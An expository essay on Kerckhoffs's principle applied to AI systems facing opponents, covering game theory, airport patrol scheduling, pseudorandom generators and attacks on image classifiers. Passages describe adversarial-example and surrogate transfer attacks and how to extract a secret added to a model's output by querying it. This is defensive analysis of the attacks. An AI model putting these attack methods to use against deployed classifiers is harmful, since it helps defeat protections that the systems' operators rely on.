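# Kerckhoffs's principle for AI: public design, secret randomness

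## Kerckhoffs's principle and the design it suggests for AI

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a word or a string of random digits, that determines how a public method scrambles a message. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published the rule in January 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article in a French military journal. Most civilian encryption now follows it, and designers of other security systems have borrowed it.

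The same division suggests a way to build an AI system that has to deal with opponents. Its makers would publish the design for anyone to test, but keep secret a random seed that determines what the system does on each occasion. Opponents could then study the system as long as they liked without learning its next move. Whether this works depends on how much of what is true of a cipher is also true of a program that acts, especially one that learned its behaviour from data.

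### A cipher for armies on the telegraph

Petitcolas (2023) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that cryptographers in the 1880s mainly wanted a secure telegraph system. Kerckhoffs began by distinguishing the needs of an army from those of a few people who exchange letters for a while. Almost any ingenious arrangement can work for the letter writers, but an army needs one method that all its commanders can use indefinitely, and they cannot renegotiate their conventions whenever they please.

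Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher system. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not need secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The last three requirements are about convenience. The system should suit the telegraph, be portable and workable by one person, and be easy to use under strain. The second requirement, that the system should not need secrecy, is now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

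By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the system's material part, its tables, codebooks and devices, not of the key. The French army of his day used a codebook. Even if every clerk was loyal, he objected, the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement if too many people held one, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could have ciphers. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy.

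Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought this too strict. They argued that field orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need only last that long, and that an army that can change its key at will has little to fear from a broken one. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has worked out one dispatch, they can immediately read every later one sent under the same key. He also doubted that officers would change their keys. He considered the ability to change them essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs's doubt about officers applies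 equally to an AI system whose operators can change its seed but never do.

### "The enemy knows the system"

The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the idea into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability pᵢ. The key selects one transformation, Tᵢ, which turns a message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, and lacks only the value of i.

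Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, but Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that they do. First, if the enemy is unsure which of several types of cipher is in use, the analyst can treat the choice of type as part of the key and give each type a probability, so the assumption is weaker than it looks. Second, he thought the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He compared it to game theory, where one assumes that the opponent "finds out" the strategy.

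Under this definition, a system with only one possible transformation has no secrecy, because the codebreaker has the same information as the intended receiver. All the protection comes from the other keys that might have been in use. An AI system that always responds to the same situation in the same way likewise has no secrecy once someone publishes it, because anyone with a copy can run it and see what it will do.

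Putting the secret in the key is also practical, because operators can replace a captured key in moments but not a design. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on codebreaking with AI, estimates that designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, whereas automated attacks spread at the speed of computing. Such attacks have also become cheap, with language-model costs for the paper's thirteen results totalling less than $1,000.

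The other reason to make a design public is that people can then examine it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed "open design" among eight principles for protecting computers. If the mechanism is separate from the keys, many reviewers can inspect it without endangering anything, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A footnote records a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that hiding a sound design still makes an attack harder and riskier. That dispute becomes serious when a design has undiscovered flaws.

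### What a bounded AI system stands to gain

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people will mostly want AI as services, which deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A system for such a job can be extremely capable without having open-ended goals, such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. Drexler thought this holds even under military and economic competition, because competitors want particular services done well, and in his view that does not in itself require general agents with aims of their own.

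Much of Drexler's case for safety rests on separating development from use. Developers build the product in one process and then release it in a stable form, so they can test it extensively before release. They can test the components one by one, ask for independent reviews, and have red teams (hired attackers) try to break the whole system. Drexler conceded that no sharp line divides safe services from unsafe agents, so a service can be more or less bounded, depending on how carefully it is designed.

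However, stability becomes a liability when the service has opponents. A patrol planner, fraud filter or bidding program faces people who gain when it fails, whereas a translator of aircraft manuals does not. If these people have a copy, they can do what the testers did and run it offline thousands of times, at no risk, until they find something it handles badly. Then they can try it on the real system. They can keep adapting their methods while the system stays the same until its next upgrade.

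The developer could hide the design, but that would sacrifice outside review to protect a secret that Shannon would expect to leak. Or the developer could let the system keep learning and replanning in the field, and give it wider discretion each time someone defeats it. That may well make the system harder to predict, but it also undoes the testing and loosens the limits that made the system attractive. Secret randomness sacrifices less than either option. The task, the permitted actions and the published design stay the same, and the only thing the opponent doesn't know is which permitted action comes next. However, randomness does not make the system better at its job, and it will not help if all the permitted actions are bad.

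### A patrol scheduler

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of roughly this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. It computed randomised schedules from a game between the police and an attacker. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), by the research group that built ARMOR, reports that the police used it for ten years. The model is a Stackelberg game. As *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes it, the defender commits first to the best randomised strategy, assuming that the attacker will observe that strategy and respond as well as possible. This applies Shannon's assumption about ciphers to patrols. The ten years of use are weak evidence that the schedules stopped anyone, because attacks on airports are so rare that the group found ARMOR especially hard to evaluate.

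In a smaller example, the police have one patrol to cover two gates, north and south, and each day a smuggler tries one of them. An unguarded north gate lets two crates through, an unguarded south gate lets one through, and a guarded gate lets none through. The police lose whatever the smuggler gains, so this is a *zero-sum game*.

The *design* is everything the police could publish: the program, the map, the value of each gate and the odds the program uses to choose where to send the patrol. A rule that gives each available action a probability is a *mixed strategy*. The best one here sends the patrol north with probability 2/3 and south with probability 1/3. A smuggler who has read the design can expect to get 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of a crate through the north gate, or 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 of a crate through the south gate. Both gates are equally good, so knowing the odds does not help.

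The *draw* is the gate the program picks on a given morning. If the smuggler can predict the draw as well, he always goes to the other gate. He then collects two crates on a third of the days and one crate on the rest, an average of 4/3 crates a day. That is twice his previous average, although the patrol visits each gate as often as before. So the police must hide the draw, and also the *key* or *seed*, the short random string from which the program computes its draws.

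How they use the secret matters as much as whether they keep it. Suppose the program makes a table once, assigning a gate to each day of the week, and follows it all year. The table is a *fixed key*, a secret chosen once and used for many inputs. A smuggler who writes down the gate each day will have the whole table after seven days. With *fresh randomness*, the program makes a new secret draw every morning, so the smuggler's records don't help predict the next gate. The seed can stay the same for months, as long as the program never reuses any of the output generated from it and nobody can work out the next draw from the earlier ones.

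Real guards have to walk from one place to the next, and *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), a paper on software for planning patrols, models the site as a graph whose edges the guard must follow. Someone who sees the guard at one end of the terminal therefore knows that she will not be at the other end a minute later, whatever the random seed. How well the patrol works depends on the probabilities of whole routes, and the best strategy may require the guard to remember her entire route so far. Planners often simplify by basing her next move only on where she is now.

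### Two tests for a secret

Machine learning took up the principle after researchers had broken most of the many defences against adversarial examples, often soon after they were proposed. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing such defences properly. It starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, so the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. It is not reasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers can only send queries and read the answers.

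A defender may still keep a small amount of information back, but has to justify doing so. For Carlini and colleagues a legitimate secret generally meets at least two conditions:

- It is easily replaceable. If it leaks, an efficient algorithm can generate a new one.
- It is not extractable. An adversary who may query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers.

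Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector v that the defender adds to the output of a neural network classifier. The vector is easy to replace, but the network f is public, so an attacker who sends in x and receives y = f(x) + v can compute f(x) and subtract it to find v with one query. The smuggler's weekly timetable can also be learned by observation, though that takes a few days longer. The French codebook was instead hard to replace, and a trained model's weights would be too, because a new set requires another training run.

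They judge that randomness the system draws afresh each time it handles an input complies with the principle, as long as the distribution is known. An evaluator can then work out how often an attack succeeds on average over the draws, and the defender cannot count an opponent's ignorance of the distribution as security.

However, a design can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still be weak. Suppose an altered image fools a randomised classifier for 99 out of 100 random draws. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret draw, even though it is replaceable and impossible to extract.

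### Four premises

An adaptive opponent studies a system and changes tactics based on its responses. A bounded AI system with a public design and a secret seed will withstand such an opponent only if four conditions are met.

1. The odds can be public without loss. In the example of the two gates they can, and game theory has a proof for zero-sum games between two players. Many real conflicts are not zero-sum, and there the question needs a separate answer.

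2. A short seed is enough. A busy system may make millions of draws, and nobody wants to guard millions of secret digits. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, against an enemy with unlimited time, takes key at least as fast as the messages come. A short seed can therefore suffice only against opponents whose computing power has limits.

3. An opponent can neither extract the secret nor succeed without it. The condition on queries deals with extraction. Success without the secret is the harder half for anything that has learned from data. If the patrol's cameras fail to recognise trucks of a certain colour, the smuggler can paint his truck and drive through either gate, on any day and under any seed.

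4. Testers can check everything except the live seed. They can run the published system on seeds of their own, as often as they like, but volume alone will not do. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, so the testers have to attack the system the way a determined opponent would. They also need some assurance that the live seed really is random, which they must get without seeing it.

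## Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

The police at the two gates lose 2/3 of a crate a day on average, whether or not the smuggler has read their odds. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions, each player has odds she can announce in advance without giving her opponent an advantage, as long as the draw stays hidden until the opponent has moved. This result, the *minimax theorem*, is the main reason to think that an AI system could publish its odds.

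### The minimax theorem

Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, introduces the theorem with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has to go first. If she has to name her move, she loses every time. In another version, she announces only the probability of each move, and a random draw picks her move after her opponent has chosen his. If she announces one third for each move, he wins, loses and ties equally often whatever he does, so going first doesn't put her at a disadvantage.

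For the general case, put the payoffs in a table with a row for each of her actions and a column for each of his. The entry Aᵢⱼ is what she receives, and he loses, when she plays row i and he plays column j. If she picks rows with probabilities xᵢ and he picks columns with probabilities yⱼ, her expected payoff is V(x, y) = Σ xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ, where the sum runs over every row and column. The theorem is the equation

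max over x of [ min over y of V(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of V(x, y) ].

On the left-hand side of the equation, she announces her odds first, and he picks the reply that is worst for her. On the right-hand side, he announces first. Moving second can't hurt a player, because he can always do what he would have done anyway. But it doesn't help him either, as long as she chose her odds well. Both sides equal the same number, which game theorists call the *value* of the game. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states that "playing first and revealing one's mixed strategy is not a disadvantage".

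Roughgarden's proof starts from the second player. Once he knows the first player's odds, he has no reason to randomise, because one of his single actions must do at least as well as any mixture of them. She therefore has only finitely many replies to consider. She chooses her odds to maximise v, the average payoff she is guaranteed whichever column he picks. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. His problem is the mirror-image linear program, and the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two have the same optimal value.

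At the two gates, let p be the probability that the patrol goes north. The smuggler expects 2(1 − p) crates if he tries the north gate and p crates if he tries the south gate. The police minimize the larger of these by making them equal, at p = 2/3, which limits him to 2/3 of a crate on average. If he tries the north gate with probability 1/3, he gets that average wherever the patrol goes, so neither side can guarantee itself a better result.

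Published odds are also easy to check. A tester can work out what each of the opponent's actions would earn against them and look at the highest figure, without trusting the program that computed the odds. The theorem also covers games in which players hold private information, such as poker, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains. However, the guarantee applies to the average result, so the patrol may still be at the wrong gate on any particular morning. This matters more if the smuggler needs to succeed only once.

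Publishing the odds works only if the draw stays hidden. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes announcing the odds from drawing an action at random and announcing that action, which lets the opponent see the result before he replies. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains the problem with a game about which network links to monitor. If the attacker could see which links the defender had picked that day, the defender's expected result would be a weighted average of what each pick would earn, which cannot exceed the best of them. She would do at least as well by always making the best pick.

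### Matching pennies and exploitability

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which this matters. A system and its opponent each show a coin. The opponent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the system shows heads with probability p, an opponent who always shows heads wins on average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per round, and an opponent who always shows tails wins 1 − 2p.

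At 50/50 both figures are zero. At 60/40 the opponent shows heads every time and wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. Even with a perfect source of randomness and each draw hidden until the coins are on the table, the system would lose about 20 over a hundred rounds. The opponent only needs to know that heads is more likely, not how any particular toss will land, and he can find that out by counting even if nobody publishes the odds.

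*Exploitability* measures this kind of loss as the amount by which a best-responding opponent's winnings against a known strategy exceed the value of the game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses the same definition. The value of matching pennies is 0, so the 60/40 strategy has an exploitability of 0.2. If the police split their patrols evenly between the two gates, the smuggler goes north every day and averages one crate. The value of that game is 2/3, so the exploitability is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) instead averages the figure over both players, so exploitability figures for two poker programs, for example, are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

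A strategy with zero exploitability can still lose a lot. Even when the patrol uses the best possible odds, the smuggler gets 2/3 of a crate on average, and the only way to reduce that is to change the game, for example by hiring a second patrol.

The odds also have to hold on each round, given everything the opponent has seen so far. If a system simply alternates heads and tails, its record is exactly 50/50, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. A system that plays millions of rounds therefore needs millions of draws with no pattern an opponent can find, though it can compute them all from a short seed.

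Playing the optimal odds means giving up possible winnings against a weak opponent. Against someone who always shows heads, a 50/50 system wins nothing on average, while a system that always showed tails would win 1 a round until the opponent noticed. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* studies such counter-strategies and defines a strategy as ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. A designer could accept a small ε to win more against weak opponents. Publishing the odds makes this less attractive, because a strong opponent can then work out exactly how to exploit the system.

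### Defended and undefended image models

One recent set of experiments seems to be evidence against publishing. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether a company that runs an image classifier should tell people that it has defended the model against adversarial examples.

Fenaux and colleagues studied attackers who can neither inspect the company's model nor send it practice queries. Such an attacker builds an adversarial example against a *surrogate*, a model of his own, and submits it, hoping it will also fool the target. They ran nine such attacks across 181 image models. Some were ordinary, and others came from a public collection of models hardened against adversarial examples. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were of the same kind.

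Earlier benchmarks had missed this because they used only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points of error to defended models, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.19. The defended surrogate's level of robustness hardly mattered, so just knowing that the target is defended helps an attacker.

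The company and the attacker therefore each have a choice of two kinds of model. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Fenaux and colleagues measured the following percentages of images that the target got wrong:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker wants a high number and the company a low one, so this is a zero-sum game. Neither kind of target is better against both surrogates. Let q be the probability that the company uses an undefended model. The attacker then expects

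- 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) with an undefended surrogate, and
- 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) with a defended one.

As at the two gates, the company does best where these are equal. That gives 23.32q = 6.40(1 − q), so q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. Putting q back into either line gives the value of the game, 36.07. If the company has to reveal which kind of model it is using, its best choice is a defended one. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. Disclosure therefore raises the attacker's score by 0.34 points, or about 17 pictures in the 5,000-image test set.

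Fenaux and colleagues did the same for all nine attacks on both datasets. The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 pairs of attack and dataset. In the other seven, one kind of model was the best choice by itself, so keeping attackers uncertain had no benefit. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, which is more realistic, the defender lost nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

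They conclude that transparency can harm security, even when a company reveals only whether its model is defended, and that hiding this helps against such attacks. The calculation is right, but their transparent company can announce only "defended" or "undefended". It has no option to say that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time without revealing when.

By their own payoffs, an attacker who has read that announcement gets 58.16 × 0.2153 + 30.01 × 0.7847 = 36.07 with an undefended surrogate, and 34.84 × 0.2153 + 36.41 × 0.7847 = 36.07 with a defended one. He got the same when the company told him nothing. The company loses nothing by publishing the odds, and loses the 0.34 points only if it reveals the draw. So the experiment is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, if the choice of model on each occasion counts as part of the secret. The company would have to make a new draw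 each time, since attackers could gradually work out which model it was using if it kept one draw for a year.

Hiding the draw also does very little here. It lowers the error rate by 0.34 points, to about 36%. Most of those errors are ordinary mistakes, because the defended models get 28.34% of images wrong without any attack, and the undefended ones 24.22%. The attack adds fewer errors to the defended model than to the undefended one whichever surrogate is used. It adds 1.67 points rather than 33.94 when the surrogate is undefended, and 8.07 rather than 10.62 when it is defended. If only these added errors counted, the company would have no reason to randomise. It gains from the mixture only because the undefended model is more accurate on normal images.

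The odds are also optimal only against the attacks the company considered. Suppose it publishes its 21.53% chance of using an undefended model, and the attacker switches to another of the nine attacks, OPS, with an undefended surrogate. OPS pays 67.96 against an undefended target and 32.01 against a defended one, so the attacker's expected payoff is 39.75. That is 3.34 points worse for the company than if it had announced a defended model, and about ten times what it hoped to save by hiding the draw. With all nine attacks included, Fenaux and colleagues put the best share of undefended models at 11.73%. Mistakes like this are a good reason to publish, because an outsider who reads the company's list of attacks can point out that OPS is missing.

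All these figures assume that the attacker does not have the target's weights, which Fenaux and colleagues consider realistic because companies guard their weights closely. A system built on Kerckhoffs's principle would publish the weights, so an attacker could work directly on both of the company's models and look for a picture that fools either one. For such a system, 36 points is probably an underestimate.

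### Patrols under observation

The ARMOR scheduler at Los Angeles airport relied on the same division between odds and draw, as Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The police had to plan as if attackers already knew the odds, but they did not have to publish anything.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, an earlier paper on the system by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so that one active today would be inactive tomorrow. This is the heads, tails, heads, tails strategy. ARMOR instead computed the odds and then drew from them. In one example, there are enough officers for two of three possible checkpoints, A, B and C, and A and B are much more valuable than C. The program might give a 70% chance to A and B together, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C, and then draw a pair for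 each time slot.

A schedule that gave every option the same chance would be just as hard to predict, but Pita and colleagues calculated that it would be much worse. In their model of a Friday, six dog teams sent to terminals with equal probability had an expected reward of −1.47, whereas three teams using ARMOR's odds had 1.37. The group got the model's payoffs from interviews with airport safety experts, so the scores measure how exploitable equal odds are only if those experts were right about what attackers want.

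Officers could override the program by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint, sometimes for good reasons such as specific intelligence about a road. But if they forbid C in the example, only A and B are left and the outcome of the draw is certain. The software warned officers when an override clashed with the computed odds, but left the decision to them. The odds an attacker would observe therefore also depended on the officers' habits, and Pita and colleagues mention psychological studies in which people were bad at randomising.

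The police also kept some of the design secret. ARMOR's model had several types of adversary, from petty criminals to terrorists, and *Deployed ARMOR Protection* treats the number of types as secure information, although its section on running times gives it as four. This secret may not have protected much. As *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* notes, an attacker who has seen the odds can choose his best target without knowing anything about the defender's preferences.

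After ARMOR came into use, the airport police made significantly more seizures of firearms and drugs, according to *AI for Social Impact*. They also made several arrests at checkpoints the program had scheduled, but Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. Other agencies adopted similar schedulers. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists one used by US air marshals since 2009 and another for Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. It also reports controlled experiments in which defenders did better when their model allowed for attackers who do not reason perfectly.

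### Conflicts that are not zero-sum

The airport game is not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues point out that an attacker may benefit from publicity even if the police catch him. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply directly, and announcing the odds can change the outcome.

Often it changes the outcome for the better. Conitzer uses a game between a leader, who picks a row, and a follower, who picks a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

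| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, because she gets more from it whichever column he picks. He can work this out, so he plays Left, and she gets 1. If she can commit to Down before he moves, he plays Right and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to choose at random, with Down slightly more likely than Up. Right is still his best reply, and she gets close to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 on average, about 1.5 more than if she kept her odds secret.

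The follower has to believe the leader's stated odds. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would rather play Up every time and collect 3, so merely stating her odds gives the follower no reason to believe her. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual answer for security forces, which is that they act every day and can build a reputation for particular odds. An AI system could do the same, or its operators could publish the program, but then opponents would need some reason to think the live system runs it.

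A leader who can commit to any odds she likes should not end up worse off than she would be without committing. She can always announce the odds she would have played in a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The follower then has no reason to switch to a reply that is worse for her, though the argument is more complicated when he has two equally good replies. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a general version of this result that deals with such ties.

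Commitment can hurt a leader whose options are limited. The player who has to announce "rock" is an extreme case, and the company that may only say "defended" or "undefended" is a mild one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that, under some restrictions on what she can commit to, a leader gets less than the lowest payoff she could have had if both sides moved at once.

It can also hurt if nobody is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives an example with four targets and one patrol, which can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. No attacker wants 3 or 4. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, which gives her 10 if the patrol is there and 9 if it isn't, to one on target 2, which gives her −2 or −3. If she covers the first pair with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from target 1 and 4 − c from target 2. She therefore announces c = 1/2,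 the most protection she can give the first pair without making him prefer target 2, and spends the other half of her time guarding targets 3 and 4, which nobody will attack. He attacks target 1 and she expects 9.5.

An attacker who cannot see her odds would expect her not to waste patrols like that. He assumes she always covers the first pair, so he attacks target 2. If she still follows her 50% plan, she gets −2.5, slightly worse than the −2 she would get from always covering the first pair.

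If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, then the best odds to announce are also Nash equilibrium odds, so the defender can use them whether or not attackers are watching. Los Angeles airport police meet this condition because each patrol covers a single target. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the opposite of the attacker's, making the game zero-sum, and shows that the defender's equilibrium odds stay the same. Air marshals don't meet the condition because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could skip a leg only by travelling as a civilian and convincing attackers that he would not intervene in a hijacking. In simulated games that broke the condition, the best odds to announce were still nearly always equilibrium odds. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

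A designer can also choose something between publishing the exact odds and publishing nothing. *Commitments with Ambiguity* (2024) considers a leader who announces a set of possible odds without saying which she will use. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) lets the defender disguise some of her resources and compares the gains from that secrecy with the gains from commitment. In a conflict that is not zero-sum, a designer would have to make that comparison with the actual payoffs before deciding how much to publish.

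## Stretching a short seed into many unpredictable moves

To play matching pennies at 50/50 for a thousand rounds, a system needs a thousand independent coin tosses. Its operators would rather guard a short seed and let a public program compute the moves from it. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that how much they lose by doing this depends almost entirely on how much computing the opponent can do.

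### The elimination strategy

Suppose first that the opponent has unlimited computing power. The design is public, so he can run the program on every possible seed and list the moves each one produces. A seed of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so his list has 2ᵏ entries, one of which is the sequence the system will play. Each round, he shows the side of the coin that comes next in most of the remaining entries. After the system shows its coin, he crosses out every entry that doesn't match.

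Take a game of four rounds and a seed of two bits, which the program turns into one of these sequences:

| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | H | H | T | T |
| 01 | H | T | T | H |
| 10 | T | H | H | T |
| 11 | T | T | H | H |

Every row and column has two heads and two tails, so a tester who only counted heads would find nothing wrong. In the first round, half the rows on the opponent's list start with heads, so he can only guess. Suppose the system shows heads. He strikes out the bottom two rows, but the remaining two differ in the second round, so he has to guess again. If the system now shows tails, only HTTH is left, so he knows the last two moves will be tails and then heads, and he wins both rounds. The other three seeds work the same way. He expects to win 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 over the four rounds, or 0.5 a round.

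For a game of n rounds, Budinich and Fortnow write the seed's length as n(1 − γ), so γ is the fraction of the necessary random bits that the system lacks. They prove that the elimination strategy wins an average of at least γ per round. In the example, γ is 1/2.

The proof tracks what the opponent wins and what he learns. Let p be the share of the remaining entries that agree with the majority. He wins the round with probability p, so he expects to gain p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. His list also shrinks, to a fraction p of its length if he wins and 1 − p if he loses. If each halving of the list counts as one bit of information, he expects to learn −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. He expects to win nothing and learn one bit when the list is evenly split, and to win 1 and learn nothing when all the entries agree. In between, his expected winnings and bits add up to a little more than 1. At p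 = 3/4, for example, he expects to win 0.5 and learn about 0.81 bits.

His winnings and the bits he learns therefore add up to at least 1 per round, or n over the whole game. The seed has only n(1 − γ) bits, so he can learn at most that many and must win at least nγ.

A system with a 200-bit seed that plays 1,000 rounds has γ = 0.8, so an opponent with unlimited computing power can make it lose at least 0.8 a round on average, or 800 in total. No program can do better with 200 bits, and one that simply plays the seed as its first 200 moves and then shows heads 800 times does equally well. Stretching the seed therefore gives no advantage against such an opponent. Shannon's result on perfect secrecy is similar, because it requires a key as long as the messages.

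Making the program react to the opponent's moves doesn't help either. Each entry on his list becomes a rule for responding to him instead of a fixed sequence. He knows his own moves, so he can still work out what the program would do next under each seed, and the same proof applies.

A finite supply of coin tosses is enough for an endless game only if later rounds matter less. By Budinich and Fortnow's formula for this case, if each round counts for 1% less than the one before, 917 tosses are enough to keep the opponent's total possible winnings after the tosses run out below 0.01. This doesn't help the police, because for them a crate in the third year is as bad as one in the first.

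### Opponents who cannot list every seed

A typical cryptographic seed has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An opponent with a billion machines, each testing a trillion seeds a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

He would soon have enough information to identify the seed. Each fair coin-flip move he sees rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 128 moves, on average about one wrong seed still fits the record along with the right one. After 140 moves, the chance that any wrong seed fits is about 1 in 4,096. From then on, the record determines the system's future moves in principle, and the system's only protection is the work it takes to find the seed. The patrol at the two gates reveals slightly less, about 0.92 bits a day, because its odds are uneven. Its moves would take about 139 days to reveal as much information as a 128-bit seed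 contains.

The elimination strategy requires the opponent to count how many of the seeds that fit the record would show heads next. Budinich and Fortnow point out that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and consider it likely to be infeasible. However, this hardness result only rules out one method in the general case. An opponent doesn't need the exact majority, since any shortcut that guesses right 51% of the time makes money. A program that played its 128-bit seed and then repeated it forever would have as many possible seeds as any other program with a 128-bit seed, but anyone could beat it from the 129th move without searching.

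The system therefore needs a *pseudorandom generator*, a public algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell from real coin tosses. To make this exact, cryptographers consider every test C that reads n bits and answers 0 or 1, and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An algorithm G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every such test and every power c,

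|Pr[C(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[C(coin tosses) = 1]| < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough.

An opponent in a game has the narrower aim of guessing the next move. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018), Blum and Micali originally defined generators by requiring that nobody who has seen the sequence so far can efficiently guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao proved that the two definitions are equivalent. A predictor is easy to turn into a test that answers 1 if the predictor guesses a bit correctly.

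The converse is more surprising, because a test might depend on something about the whole sequence, such as the total number of heads. The usual proof starts with a test whose chance of outputting 1 differs by ε between generated sequences and coin tosses. It then uses mixed sequences, which take their first i bits from the generator and the rest from real tosses. As i goes from 0 to n, the test's chance of outputting 1 changes by ε in total, so at some step it changes by at least ε/n. That step replaces only one toss with a generated bit, so the test can help someone guess that bit correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n.

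Budinich and Fortnow apply the same reasoning to matching pennies. Suppose a feasible opponent wins more than 1/nᵏ a round on average against a system that plays the generator's output. Then his expected winnings exceed 1/nᵏ in at least one round. A tester can take any sequence, play this opponent against it, and answer 1 if he wins that round. He wins the round exactly half the time against real coin tosses, but with probability above 1/2 + 1/(2nᵏ) against the generator. The tester can therefore tell the generator from coin tosses, which contradicts the generator's definition, so no feasible opponent can win this much.

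### Building generators from one-way functions

Cryptographers build generators from *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. If someone picks an n-bit x at random and reveals only f(x), any feasible algorithm has less than a 1/nᶜ chance of finding an input that gives the same output, for every c and large enough n. Inverting f must be hard for a random x, because if it were hard only for a few rare inputs, the seed would almost never be one of them and the function would be useless here.

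In one part of their paper, Budinich and Fortnow use a generator built from a one-way function f that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The seed consists of two strings of equal length, x and y. The generator computes f(x), then f(f(x)), and so on, n times. For each result, it counts the ones in the positions where y has a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if y is 0110 and the result is 1011, the second and third positions hold 0 and 1, so the output bit is 1.

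The program then plays these bits in reverse, starting with the last one it computed. If it played them in the original order, an opponent who learned one intermediate result could apply f to it repeatedly and compute every later move. In reverse order, the next move comes from the result computed just before that one, so he would have to invert f to find it. Cryptographers have proved that guessing such a bit noticeably better than chance is about as hard as inverting f completely.

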